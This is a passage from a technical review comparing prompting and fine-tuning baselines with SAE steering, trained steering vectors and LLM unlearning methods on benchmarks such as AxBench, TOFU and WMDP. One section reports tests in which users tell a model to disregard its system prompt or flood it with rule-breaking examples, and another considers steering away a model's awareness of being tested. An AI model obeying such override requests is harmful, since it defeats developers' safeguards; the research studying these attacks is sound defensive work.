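Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, followed by the two fine-tuning methods. SAE features did worse even than difference-in-means. The gap between prompting and activation steering depends slightly on whether LoReFT counts as steering. AxBench classes it as fine-tuning, although it edits activations. On layer 10 of the smaller model, LoReFT scored 0.701 and the prompt scored 0.698, but on the larger model the prompt scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77.

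In the prompt baseline for detection, GPT-4o mini read the text and rated how strongly the concept was present. The best three methods (difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1) were statistically tied. As with harmful intent, plain directions did better than SAE features. However, the bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and uses no activations, came within 0.03 of the top score, which makes this half of the benchmark less informative. Wu and colleagues explain that the classifier exploits statistical regularities in text written by a language model.

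The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead of Neuronpedia descriptions to find the best feature for each concept. So the dictionary often contained a good detector, but it wasn't the feature with the matching description. Steering didn't improve with these features.

The gap between detection and steering is even wider for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. A probe's weights only have to separate two groups of activations, and some of them may do so by cancelling out irrelevant variation. Adding those weights to the activations won't push the model towards the concept. The difference-in-means vector points from one group to the other, so it is a more natural direction for steering.

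Tuning may have widened the split between detection and steering results, because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for the probe, ReFT-r1 and several other methods by their detection scores on ten concepts. They used the quality of the steered text to set only the steering factor.

### Choosing features by what they do

A Neuronpedia description covers which texts activate a feature, but amplifying the feature may have a quite different effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary". Moderate amplification had no useful effect, and strong amplification made the model write "school" over and over, as if each word came after "primary". A layer 22 feature promotes the word "hair" without detecting it, and amplifying that feature produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy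 hair.

Arad and colleagues measure this difference with an output score. They first multiply the feature's dictionary direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and check how far those tokens have moved up:

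output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) × p.

Here r is the best rank among the 20 tokens, V is the vocabulary size and p is the probability of the token with that rank. The calculation needs one model run per feature and no labelled data. High scores are common in roughly the last third of the layers and rare in the first half.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B without the features that had low output scores. With the strictest cut-off, SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original paper. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The layer 31 score is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.401, but the layer 20 score is about 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630. Arad and colleagues report the layer 20 score as 90.7% of the best method's, a ratio that fits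 LoRA's 0.602 rather than ReFT-r1's score. Prompting still scored about twice as high as SAE steering, at 1.075 and 1.072.

Much of the apparent improvement comes from changes in the test. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and partly different instructions, but copied the competing methods' scores from the original paper. They also averaged each grade over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can never lower a score and often raises it. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with grades of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

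Their control run gives a better estimate of the filter's effect. Without any filter, SAE features scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the new set-up, far above the original figures. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference, and the order of averaging is another likely cause. Compared with these unfiltered scores, the filter improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

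The filter also makes the task easier. AxBench tests each method on all 500 of its concepts, whereas a filter discards the concepts whose features have little effect. In a sample of features from every layer, Arad and colleagues found that even a cut-off ten times looser than the one used for the headline scores removed about 60% of them. The average score over the remaining concepts is no use to someone who wants to steer towards a discarded one.

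*From Input to Output* (2026) deals with this by measuring the score at every level of coverage, the share of concepts that a filter keeps. In its filter, a language model judges each feature using evidence of what activates it and how it affects the output. On 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this raised the area under the score–coverage curve by 23.2% compared with no filter, and by 30.5% compared with filtering by output score. This implies that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered score was only 0.140, so a 23% gain still leaves SAE steering far below the 0.731 that prompting reached on that layer.

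Part of the difficulty may be that an SAE can split one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so a selection that includes them should do better. But this requires first training a probe on labeled data, which removes some of the advantage of using an SAE, which needs no labels.

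### Training a better steering vector

The largest gains came from leaving SAEs aside and training the steering vector directly. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a team that includes four of the people behind AxBench, developed a training objective called reference-free preference steering, or RePS. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without (y⁻). While the vector is active, training tries to increase

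Δ = (β / |y⁺|) log P(y⁺) − (1 / |y⁻|) log P(y⁻).

P is the steered model's probability for an answer, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model gives the concept answer a low probability. A second term trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer when the part of the activations along the vector is removed. The same vector can then add or suppress a concept.

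"Reference-free" means that the objective doesn't penalize departures from the original model. An earlier preference method, BiPO, keeps the steered model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for steering, because the desired answers are often ones the original model would almost never give, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. BiPO vectors scored about 0.2 on AxBench.

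The next table compares prompting with three versions of a single trained vector. The first comes from the original AxBench paper. The second is trained with the same ordinary next-word loss but is better tuned, and the third uses RePS.

| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector in AxBench | Retuned vector, ordinary loss | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.072 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
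| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.024 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.008 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

On the smallest model, the RePS vector beat the prompt at layer 10, and LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat it at both layers. The prompt won every comparison on models of 9B and larger. The vector's best score was 83% of the prompt's on the 9B model, and 83% and 82% on the two larger models, so the relative gap did not shrink with size. The Gemma 3 scores are all higher, partly because Wu, Yu and colleagues used a different set of 100 concepts and allowed much longer answers.

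In the original AxBench, a vector trained with the ordinary loss was the worst method, averaging 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues retuned it with a search of 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective, and they varied the steering strength at random during training so that the vector worked at many strengths. It then averaged 0.650 on the same four settings, more than ReFT-r1 or LoRA had scored there. The new objective, RePS, raised the average to 0.720. About nine tenths of the total improvement therefore came from the search and the varied steering strength, and one tenth from RePS. On Gemma 3 12B, where the search used 168 runs, RePS added only 0.011.

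Wu, Yu and colleagues gave both objectives the same search budget, which makes the comparison informative. If they had compared RePS with the published 0.026, they could have claimed an almost thirtyfold improvement, and an AI agent rewarded based on that score would have had little reason to look for the real cause.

### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen revisited SAE features in 2026. They claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the features they selected only came close to AxBench's LoRA score and scored below prompting.

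They suspected that the Neuronpedia descriptions were the problem and replaced them with labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active elsewhere. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best feature–tag pairs from each of 11 forums. They developed the procedure on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with seven forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums from tuning.

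Keeping the 50 best pairs changes the task in much the same way as Arad and colleagues' filter. AxBench sampled its concepts from a list and tested every method on them. The new test leaves out topics that the SAE represents badly. It fairly tests whether an SAE contains *some* features that steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards a concept somebody else has chosen.

The labels are also simpler. A tag such as "dinosaur" is easier to act on than an AxBench concept like "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Prompting scores also rose when Jørgensen and Hansen used the new labels, and they suggest that the model understands simple labels better. However, they did not retrain LoRA, so the near-tie compares SAE features on the simpler labels with LoRA's old score on the harder AxBench concepts. LoRA would probably have gained from easier concepts too.

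Jørgensen and Hansen also give steering strength as a reason for the difference. They say that Wu and colleagues chose one strength on held-out instructions and used it for all features, whereas they themselves set it separately for each pair. But the AxBench paper's steering section describes choosing the best factor "independently for every concept", and an appendix notes that the best strength varies between concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose more carefully, with 20 answers at each of 20 strengths and repeated cross-validation, which should reduce bad choices. But both papers tuned strength per concept, so per-concept tuning can't be the main explanation for the higher scores.

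The relabelled features did have the effects their labels described. On the concept grade alone, they closed most of the gap to prompting, while randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia descriptions remained well behind. Removing the output score changed this result only modestly. So Neuronpedia's labels probably did make SAE features look worse in AxBench than they are.

The remaining gap comes mainly from side effects. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. The response scored 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 0 overall. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then advised the user to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and for that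 reason doubt that it is much use in production.

The judge also made mistakes. A "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse when the question was about a chicken, and a "spain" feature made it write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave both outputs 0 for the concept. Such errors could lower steering's scores more than prompting's, since a prompted model usually names the concept outright. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people were somewhat more generous than GPT-4o mini on some grades, but it gave no clear evidence that the judge was biased against particular methods.

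The positive result may not extend beyond Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with a different public collection of SAEs and could not steer that model well.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

The AxBench scores lend some support to Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint that prompting benefits from the model's training in following instructions. From the 2B to the 9B model, prompting's average score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1's fell slightly. A prompted model also receives both tasks in words and can adapt its answer to satisfy both, whereas a steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction whatever the question is.

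But SAEs would still rank below other methods if prompting were left out. Difference-in-means, which adds a vector to the activations exactly as SAE steering does, scored higher. So did LoRA, which had 72 example answers per concept and no steering prompt.

The SAEs also had advantages. The concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features, and the steering methods had 14 factors to try per concept, while prompting had one attempt. Prompting does rely on expensive training that someone else paid for, but so does using an SAE from Gemma Scope, and it would be odd to count only one of these costs.

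The objection is stronger for someone studying how a model represents a concept, and the right comparison is then between vectors, perhaps in a base model. When the goal is control, prompting belongs in the ranking, and it is the only ranked method that works without access to the model's weights or activations.

### Where steering may have an advantage

Other text can contradict a prompt. For example, a company might instruct the model never to do something in the system prompt (the developer's text that comes before the conversation), and a user might then ask the model to ignore that instruction. The user cannot remove a steering vector by asking the model to ignore it.

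Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by using their vectors to suppress concepts. Without an attack, prompting worked better. On Gemma 3 27B, an instruction to avoid a concept scored 1.258, and the RePS vector scored 1.031. The researchers then took 20 rules that a program can check and had users explicitly ask the model to disregard the system prompt.

| Suppression under attack | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
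|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, ordinary loss | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vectors did much better. The attack also worked better on larger models, and Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to disobey. The same skill makes prompting a strong baseline in ordinary use.

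The result was less one-sided for a second attack, which filled the conversation with many examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, the model was prone to reveal the instruction placed after the message in its answers.

These attack tests left out fine-tuning. A developer worried about users overriding a prompt can train the behaviour into the weights, which, like steering, users can't delete. Wu, Yu and colleagues note that the suppression performance of LoRA and LoReFT has yet to be evaluated. The evidence so far shows that steering resists this kind of attack better than a prompt does, but not that it is the best available defence.

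Steering could also help when a prompt would disturb the behaviour under study. For example, a researcher may want to know how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Telling the model that the situation is real may make it more suspicious, and the model will be responding to that statement as well. A vector that weakens the model's representation of being tested adds no text to the conversation. It can have side effects, as the trip to Alabama showed, so the researcher would need to check that random vectors of the same size don't change the behaviour just as much. AxBench and its successors measure how well a method adds or suppresses a named topic or rule, so a method's rank there is weak evidence of how well it would work for this purpose.

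Jørgensen and Hansen also see a use for steering in research, as a way to check feature labels. If a feature is labeled "dinosaur" and amplifying it makes the model suggest dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about graduate school applications, the label is probably right about what the feature does. It doesn't matter for this purpose that a prompt could have produced better names, because the steered text is used as evidence about the feature.

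## Forgetting and relearning tests: prompts, plain fine-tuning and specialised unlearning

A steering method succeeds if it changes the model's text in the intended way. Unlearning usually has a stricter goal, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the chosen data. Researchers can therefore compare the unlearned model with a second model trained on everything except those data. Retraining a large commercial model is far too expensive, which is why people want unlearning, but retraining on a small benchmark takes minutes.

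In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author, most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. A model trained on facts about Sullivan gave the correct title, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. A model retrained without those facts made up a title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*. A model that had collapsed, as sometimes happens during unlearning, repeated the word "keen". Unlearning should produce something like the made-up title, which is fluent and relevant but shows no knowledge of the removed facts.

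### Two benchmarks

Sullivan comes from *TOFU*, a data set by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (the forget set) while remembering the others (the retain set). Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

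To compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

truth ratio = average P(wrong answer) / P(right answer, reworded),

with every probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that still knows the fact gives the right answer a high probability, so its ratio is low. A statistical test then compares the ratios of the two models, and its p-value serves as the score for forgetting. Above 0.05, the test can't reliably tell the models apart. One drawback is that p-values depend on the number of questions. The smallest forget set has 40 and the largest 400, so the same difference between the models gives a much lower score on the largest.

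The other main benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), uses multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to test knowledge that might help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It has no retrained reference model, because that would mean training a language model from scratch without the dangerous material. Researchers instead look for accuracy near 25%, the result of guessing among four options, and use MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, to check that the model still knows other things.

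### The specialised objectives

In the formulas below, L_F is the average next-word loss on the forget set and L_R is the same loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, by minimising

loss = −L_F.

This loss has no lower limit because the model can always make the right answer less likely, so it keeps falling even after the text has turned into gibberish. Lu and colleagues add that the lowest possible probability is the wrong target, because their retrained model gave some forget-set answers a fairly high probability and others a very low one, depending on how well the remaining data explained them.

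Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage:

loss = −L_F + L_R.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures progress against the original model:

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (P / P₀)^β).

P is the probability the model now assigns to a forget-set answer, P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β is a constant. Once P is far below P₀, the loss is close to zero, so further training does less to lower P. Researchers often add a retain term here too.

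RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) came out together with WMDP and works on activations instead of answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe its loss, which in symbols is

loss = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖².

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation at that layer, x_F and x_R are texts on the unwanted topic and on other topics, u is a fixed random vector, and c and α are constants. Training pushes the activations towards a meaningless vector when the text concerns the unwanted topic, and keeps them close to the original model's activations otherwise.

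Simple methods play several different roles in these studies:

- A prompt or filter tells the model to withhold the knowledge, or blocks answers that contain it, without changing the weights.
- Plain fine-tuning on the retain set relies on the model forgetting whatever it no longer practises.
- Plain fine-tuning on refusals or wrong answers trains the model to give a new answer to the old question.
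- Fine-tuning after unlearning serves as a relearning test of the other methods.

### Prompts and filters

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tried prompts and filters on three benchmarks. One of these, designed by Eldan and Russinovich, measures how familiar a model seems with the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4 rates the model's answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5, and a lower score means better unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on text that replaced Harry Potter material with neutral predictions. Thaker and colleagues instead told the model to answer as if it had never known the books.

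The prompt halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further. Prompting worked better with stronger models. With the prompt, Llama-2-13B scored lower than Llama-2-7B did after the 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than any Llama 2 model, fine-tuned or not. These comparisons between different models don't show that a prompt beats fine-tuning on the same model. GPT-4 got its low score by refusing to answer, although the prompt also told it not to reveal that it had unlearned anything.

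The prompt cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the material it was meant to forget, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 55.7%. On two of the other three general benchmarks, the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning.

On TOFU, the prompt didn't change the answers at all, so Thaker and colleagues tried output filters. When GPT-4 checked each answer for information about the forgotten authors, it blocked between 92% and 98% of the answers it should have blocked and let through more than 99% of the others. On the larger forget sets, Llama-2-7B without extra training also blocked most of the legitimate answers. Training a single linear layer on top of the frozen model, essentially a linear probe, fixed this and worked about as well as GPT-4.

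Searching for the authors' names also worked, blocking at least 92% of the forget-set answers and none of the others. The task was easy, because Maini and colleagues had told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question. Thaker and colleagues sensibly concluded that a benchmark should not be so easy to classify. They also noted that their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with TOFU's own scores, and that a filter would fail the statistical comparison with a retrained model.

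WMDP answers are single letters, so an output filter has no content to check. Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They asked Llama-2-7B whether each question would suit a general college exam, and if not, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares this method with RMU and a plain prompt by percentage of correct answers.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | All of MMLU |
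|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 |

The filter did not match RMU at forgetting. If the target is 25% accuracy, the filter closed 42% of the gap in biology and 35% in cybersecurity, while RMU closed 84% and 83%. But the filter was more precise. RMU reduced accuracy on ordinary college-level virology to the level of guessing, while the filter mostly preserved it. Thaker and colleagues say the plain prompt is a useful sanity check and may not be a realistic competitor here.

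A later test was even less favourable to prompting. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Zephyr-7B write out its answers, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared the probabilities of the options. They also recorded how often the model gave one of the available options. Their method, CURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a trained corrector that looks up the facts to be withheld and rewrites any answer that contains them.

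| Method | WMDP biology, correct | WMDP biology, valid answers | MMLU, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 62.5% | 97.3% | 54.6% |
| Prompt | 52.6% | 94.5% | 44.3% |
| NPO | 0.9% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| RMU | 1.9% | 7.5% | 50.4% |
| CURE | 0.1% | 97.4% | 54.5% |

The prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU as much as on the dangerous questions. After RMU or NPO, the models gave almost no correct answers, but only because they rarely gave a valid answer at all.

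CURE has the best scores in the table, but its results don't look like ignorance. A model that had never learned the material would still answer correctly about a quarter of the time by chance. CURE gives a valid answer 97% of the time but almost never the correct one, which requires information about which answer is correct. That may be fine for a chatbot that must withhold information, but it shows that the lowest score isn't always the closest to real forgetting.

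Prompts worked better with stronger models on the Harry Potter benchmark, so a current model might be better at following an instruction to withhold knowledge than Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023.

### Plain fine-tuning against the specialised objectives

Lu and colleagues compared their method, DareU, with baselines that included plain fine-tuning on the retain set. DareU uses reinforcement learning, with a small classifier that predicts whose data an answer came from. The model gets a higher reward when its answer can't be traced to the data it should forget.

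They measured answers with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. Then they combined three comparisons with the retrained model into one score:

combined score = (1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on test set).

A gap is the absolute difference in ROUGE, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. Both models in the table had to forget 20 TOFU authors. The two ROUGE columns are for Llama-2-7B.

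| Method | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Combined, Llama-2-7B | Combined, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.455 | 0.501 |
| Retrained model | 0.381 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Plain fine-tuning, retain set | 0.772 | 0.887 | 0.563 | 0.702 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0.614 | 0.406 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.239 | 0.638 |
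| "I don't know" training | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.548 | 0.668 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 | 0.797 |

By the combined score, plain fine-tuning beat gradient ascent and NPO on both models, and also beat gradient difference on Qwen3-8B. But it caused little forgetting. On each model, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untouched model's forget-set score and the retrained model's. It ranks fairly high because it did little damage. On Llama-2-7B, even the untouched model beat NPO, so fine-tuning's win over NPO there reflects how badly NPO did more than the strength of the baseline.

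Plain fine-tuning did worse on the second data set, in which the models had to forget 400 abstracts of scientific papers. Gradient difference beat it on both models, and fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 0.895 to 0.763 on the abstracts the model was supposed to retain. DareU had the highest combined score in all four comparisons.

Lu and colleagues tuned the methods more evenly than many studies do, though still modestly. They tried four learning rates for the baselines and ran plain fine-tuning for one pass through the retain set. The lowest of these rates was ten times the one Maini and colleagues had used for unlearning. This may not have mattered, because Lu and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices, which usually tolerate higher rates. But gradient ascent scored almost zero both on the TOFU authors the model should forget and on those it should remember, so I would want to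 see a gentler setting before blaming the objective.

Training on refusals is a stronger baseline if the aim is only to stop the model from revealing facts. Maini and colleagues' version uses the ordinary next-word loss,

loss = L_R + L_IDK,

where L_IDK is the loss on the forget-set questions with answers such as "I do not know the answer". In Lu and colleagues' results, "I don't know" training nearly eliminated the old answers and preserved most of the others, which neither NPO nor gradient ascent managed. (They describe it as preference optimisation, although Maini and colleagues had found a true preference loss unstable and used the ordinary one instead.) Its combined score is mediocre because the retrained model doesn't refuse. It makes something up, and its invented answers share many words with the real ones.

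Lu and colleagues point out that refusals can expose the people who asked to be forgotten. If a model answers questions about most authors but refuses to discuss one, anyone can work out that this author's data were removed.

None of the four methods in the original TOFU paper, including training on refusals, unlearned effectively. With two authors to forget, Llama-2-7B's p-value never rose above 0.01, even where the model stayed useful. With more authors to forget, some methods reached high p-values but left the models unusable.

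*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for ordinary training. It fine-tuned models on wrong answers, using LoRA and the ordinary next-word loss. To remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, it trained the model to say that the capital is Lyon, or that it is not Paris. The paper says this loss makes the wrong answers less likely, but its formula makes them more likely, as in any fine-tuning. Across four data sets, including TOFU, the share of questions on which the model no longer gave the old answer was 4 to 7 percentage points higher than with NPO, and performance on unrelated tasks was 2 to 3 points higher.

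So ordinary fine-tuning can beat specialised objectives in a published comparison, though the baseline here was the researchers' own method, which they had good reason to tune well. On every data set, it also beat an earlier LoRA method that had the same kind of objective. The researchers credit their choice of which layers to adapt, a search over the size of the LoRA matrices, early stopping and more varied wrong answers. As with the retuned steering vectors, much of the gain came from setting up an ordinary loss carefully.

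The success measure is also lenient. A model that answers "The capital of France is not Paris" reveals something about what it was trained to forget. None of the paper's four scores measures whether the fact returns after further training.

NPO's results depend heavily on the set-up. In Liu and colleagues' TOFU test, it kept 92% of the model's general performance. In Lu and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B, the model lost about two thirds of its score on the retained authors, and in Kim and colleagues' WMDP test, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. The models and measures differ, but NPO's formula alone can't explain such different results. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes unlearning research as fragmented, provides shared code to address this, and uses it to compare eight methods on ten metrics. Kim and colleagues took their baselines from this code. Shared code removes some accidental differences,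 but researchers still have to give each method a fair tuning budget.

The evidence for plain fine-tuning is therefore mixed. Training on the retain set alone has not matched the best specialised methods, because the model forgets too little, but training on refusals or wrong answers can match or beat several specialised objectives at changing the model's outputs.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

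Doshi and Stickland tested whether unlearned knowledge was gone. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text. They needed about ten tuning runs for each combination of method, model and data set, and found that results varied a lot between checkpoints of the same run. They then trained the unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP.

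| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, when it answered | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 72.0% |

After 1,000 steps of training, accuracy returned to almost exactly its original level or slightly above it, and in most cases 100 steps were enough. General web pages contain some biology, but it is hard to see how such brief training could teach a model to answer expert questions it knew nothing about, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

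Even before the extra training, Zephyr was as accurate as the original model when it answered a question after LLMU, so LLMU had mostly stopped it from answering. RMU disrupted the answers themselves more.

Doshi and Stickland also found that rewording or translating the questions, or putting unrelated solved examples before them, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. These relative gains are large because the starting scores were close to zero. The largest, 1,750%, took Llama 3 from 1.0% to 17.8% on the cybersecurity questions, which is still below the score expected from random guessing. Further training is much stronger evidence, since it restored the whole score.

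Łucki and colleagues (2024), whom Doshi and Stickland cite, reached similar conclusions. They almost completely undid unlearning by fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples, and their experiments suggest that NPO has the same weakness.

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, looked for the reason in the model's activations. They divided TOFU into data to forget, data to keep and data the model had never seen. If unlearning had removed the data to forget, its activations should have resembled those for the unseen data. Before unlearning, the activations for all three groups looked alike. After gradient difference or NPO, the data to forget formed a separate cluster far from both of the others, which means the model had learned to recognise the questions it was supposed to forget.

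Ren and colleagues then combined ordinary questions with forbidden ones, such as asking where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote one of the invented books. The model's answers to the ordinary questions got worse, as if the forbidden part had triggered a general shutdown. The cluster plots are weak evidence on their own because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two, but the combined questions also suggest that these methods build something like an input filter into the weights.

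A filter of this kind can miss questions that are worded indirectly. Kim and colleagues rewrote the TOFU questions to describe an author without naming her, for instance as a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. On these questions, RMU, which changes the model's weights, reduced leaks by only 6.7% compared with the original model. ECO, a guardrail that leaves the weights unchanged, detects sensitive questions and corrupts them before they reach the model. It reduced leaks by 11.2%. CURE reduced them by 69.2%, presumably because it checks the answer as well as the question.

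Relearning tests can show that an unlearning method only hid knowledge, but they can miss hidden knowledge if the tester chooses the wrong data or stops too soon, so they need thorough tuning too. They also need a control, because a model can learn a fact for the first time during the test. On TOFU, researchers can give the retrained model the same extra training and see whether the unlearned model recovers the facts any faster. WMDP has no such reference model, so training on unrelated text is a more convincing test there.

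### What a tie means

Maini and colleagues left prompts out of TOFU because, they argued, prompts give no real privacy under the right to be forgotten, since the data still influence the model. Thaker and colleagues disagree, arguing that if a company has already released the weights, nobody can remove the data from the existing copies. If it hasn't, users see only the model's outputs, and a filter can protect those as well as fine-tuning can. They add that nobody has shown that either approach satisfies the law.

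I think Thaker and colleagues are right that a prompt or filter is a proper baseline when a company keeps its model behind an interface and wants certain facts withheld. A specialised method then has to leak less, do less damage or cost less than that baseline. However, their tests assume that users don't try to trick the model, so a company that expects hostile users would need to repeat the comparison with attacks on both methods.

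A prompt removes no knowledge, so when it matches an unlearning method on a benchmark, the benchmark isn't measuring removal. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can leave out the developer's prompt or filter. RMU does change the weights, but in Doshi and Stickland's test on Zephyr, further training undid most of its effect. The final biology score was below the original by less than 2% of the gap between the original score and guessing, so RMU was almost no better for removal than a baseline that removes nothing.

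## Control experiments with random, untrained and text-only baselines

Some unlearning methods scored well because the model had stopped answering, even though it still had the knowledge. Control experiments test for this kind of mismatch between a score and its supposed cause. If a method scores just as well without the component it supposedly depends on, the score isn't evidence that the component contributes.

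An ingredient may still be useful even if a baseline without it scores just as well. Suppose an SAE for a trained network and an SAE for an untrained one get equally good scores for how easy their features are to describe. The first SAE may still have found something that the second has not, but those scores are not evidence of it.

Often the score falls only partway, and then it helps to compare the fall with what guessing would achieve:

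share lost = (full method − control) / (full method − guessing).

If a method scores 0.80, its control 0.70 and guessing 0.50, removing the ingredient costs a third of what the method had achieved.

### Saliency maps and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture an image classifier supposedly relied on. They ran each method on a trained network, an untrained one with random weights, and one trained with shuffled labels. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should look very different for the other two networks. The maps from Guided Backprop barely changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data.

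*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the result depends on the pictures, because a correct explanation can look like a drawing of the edges when a picture contains only one object. In its tests, each picture contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and only one determined the right label. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different, so it passed.

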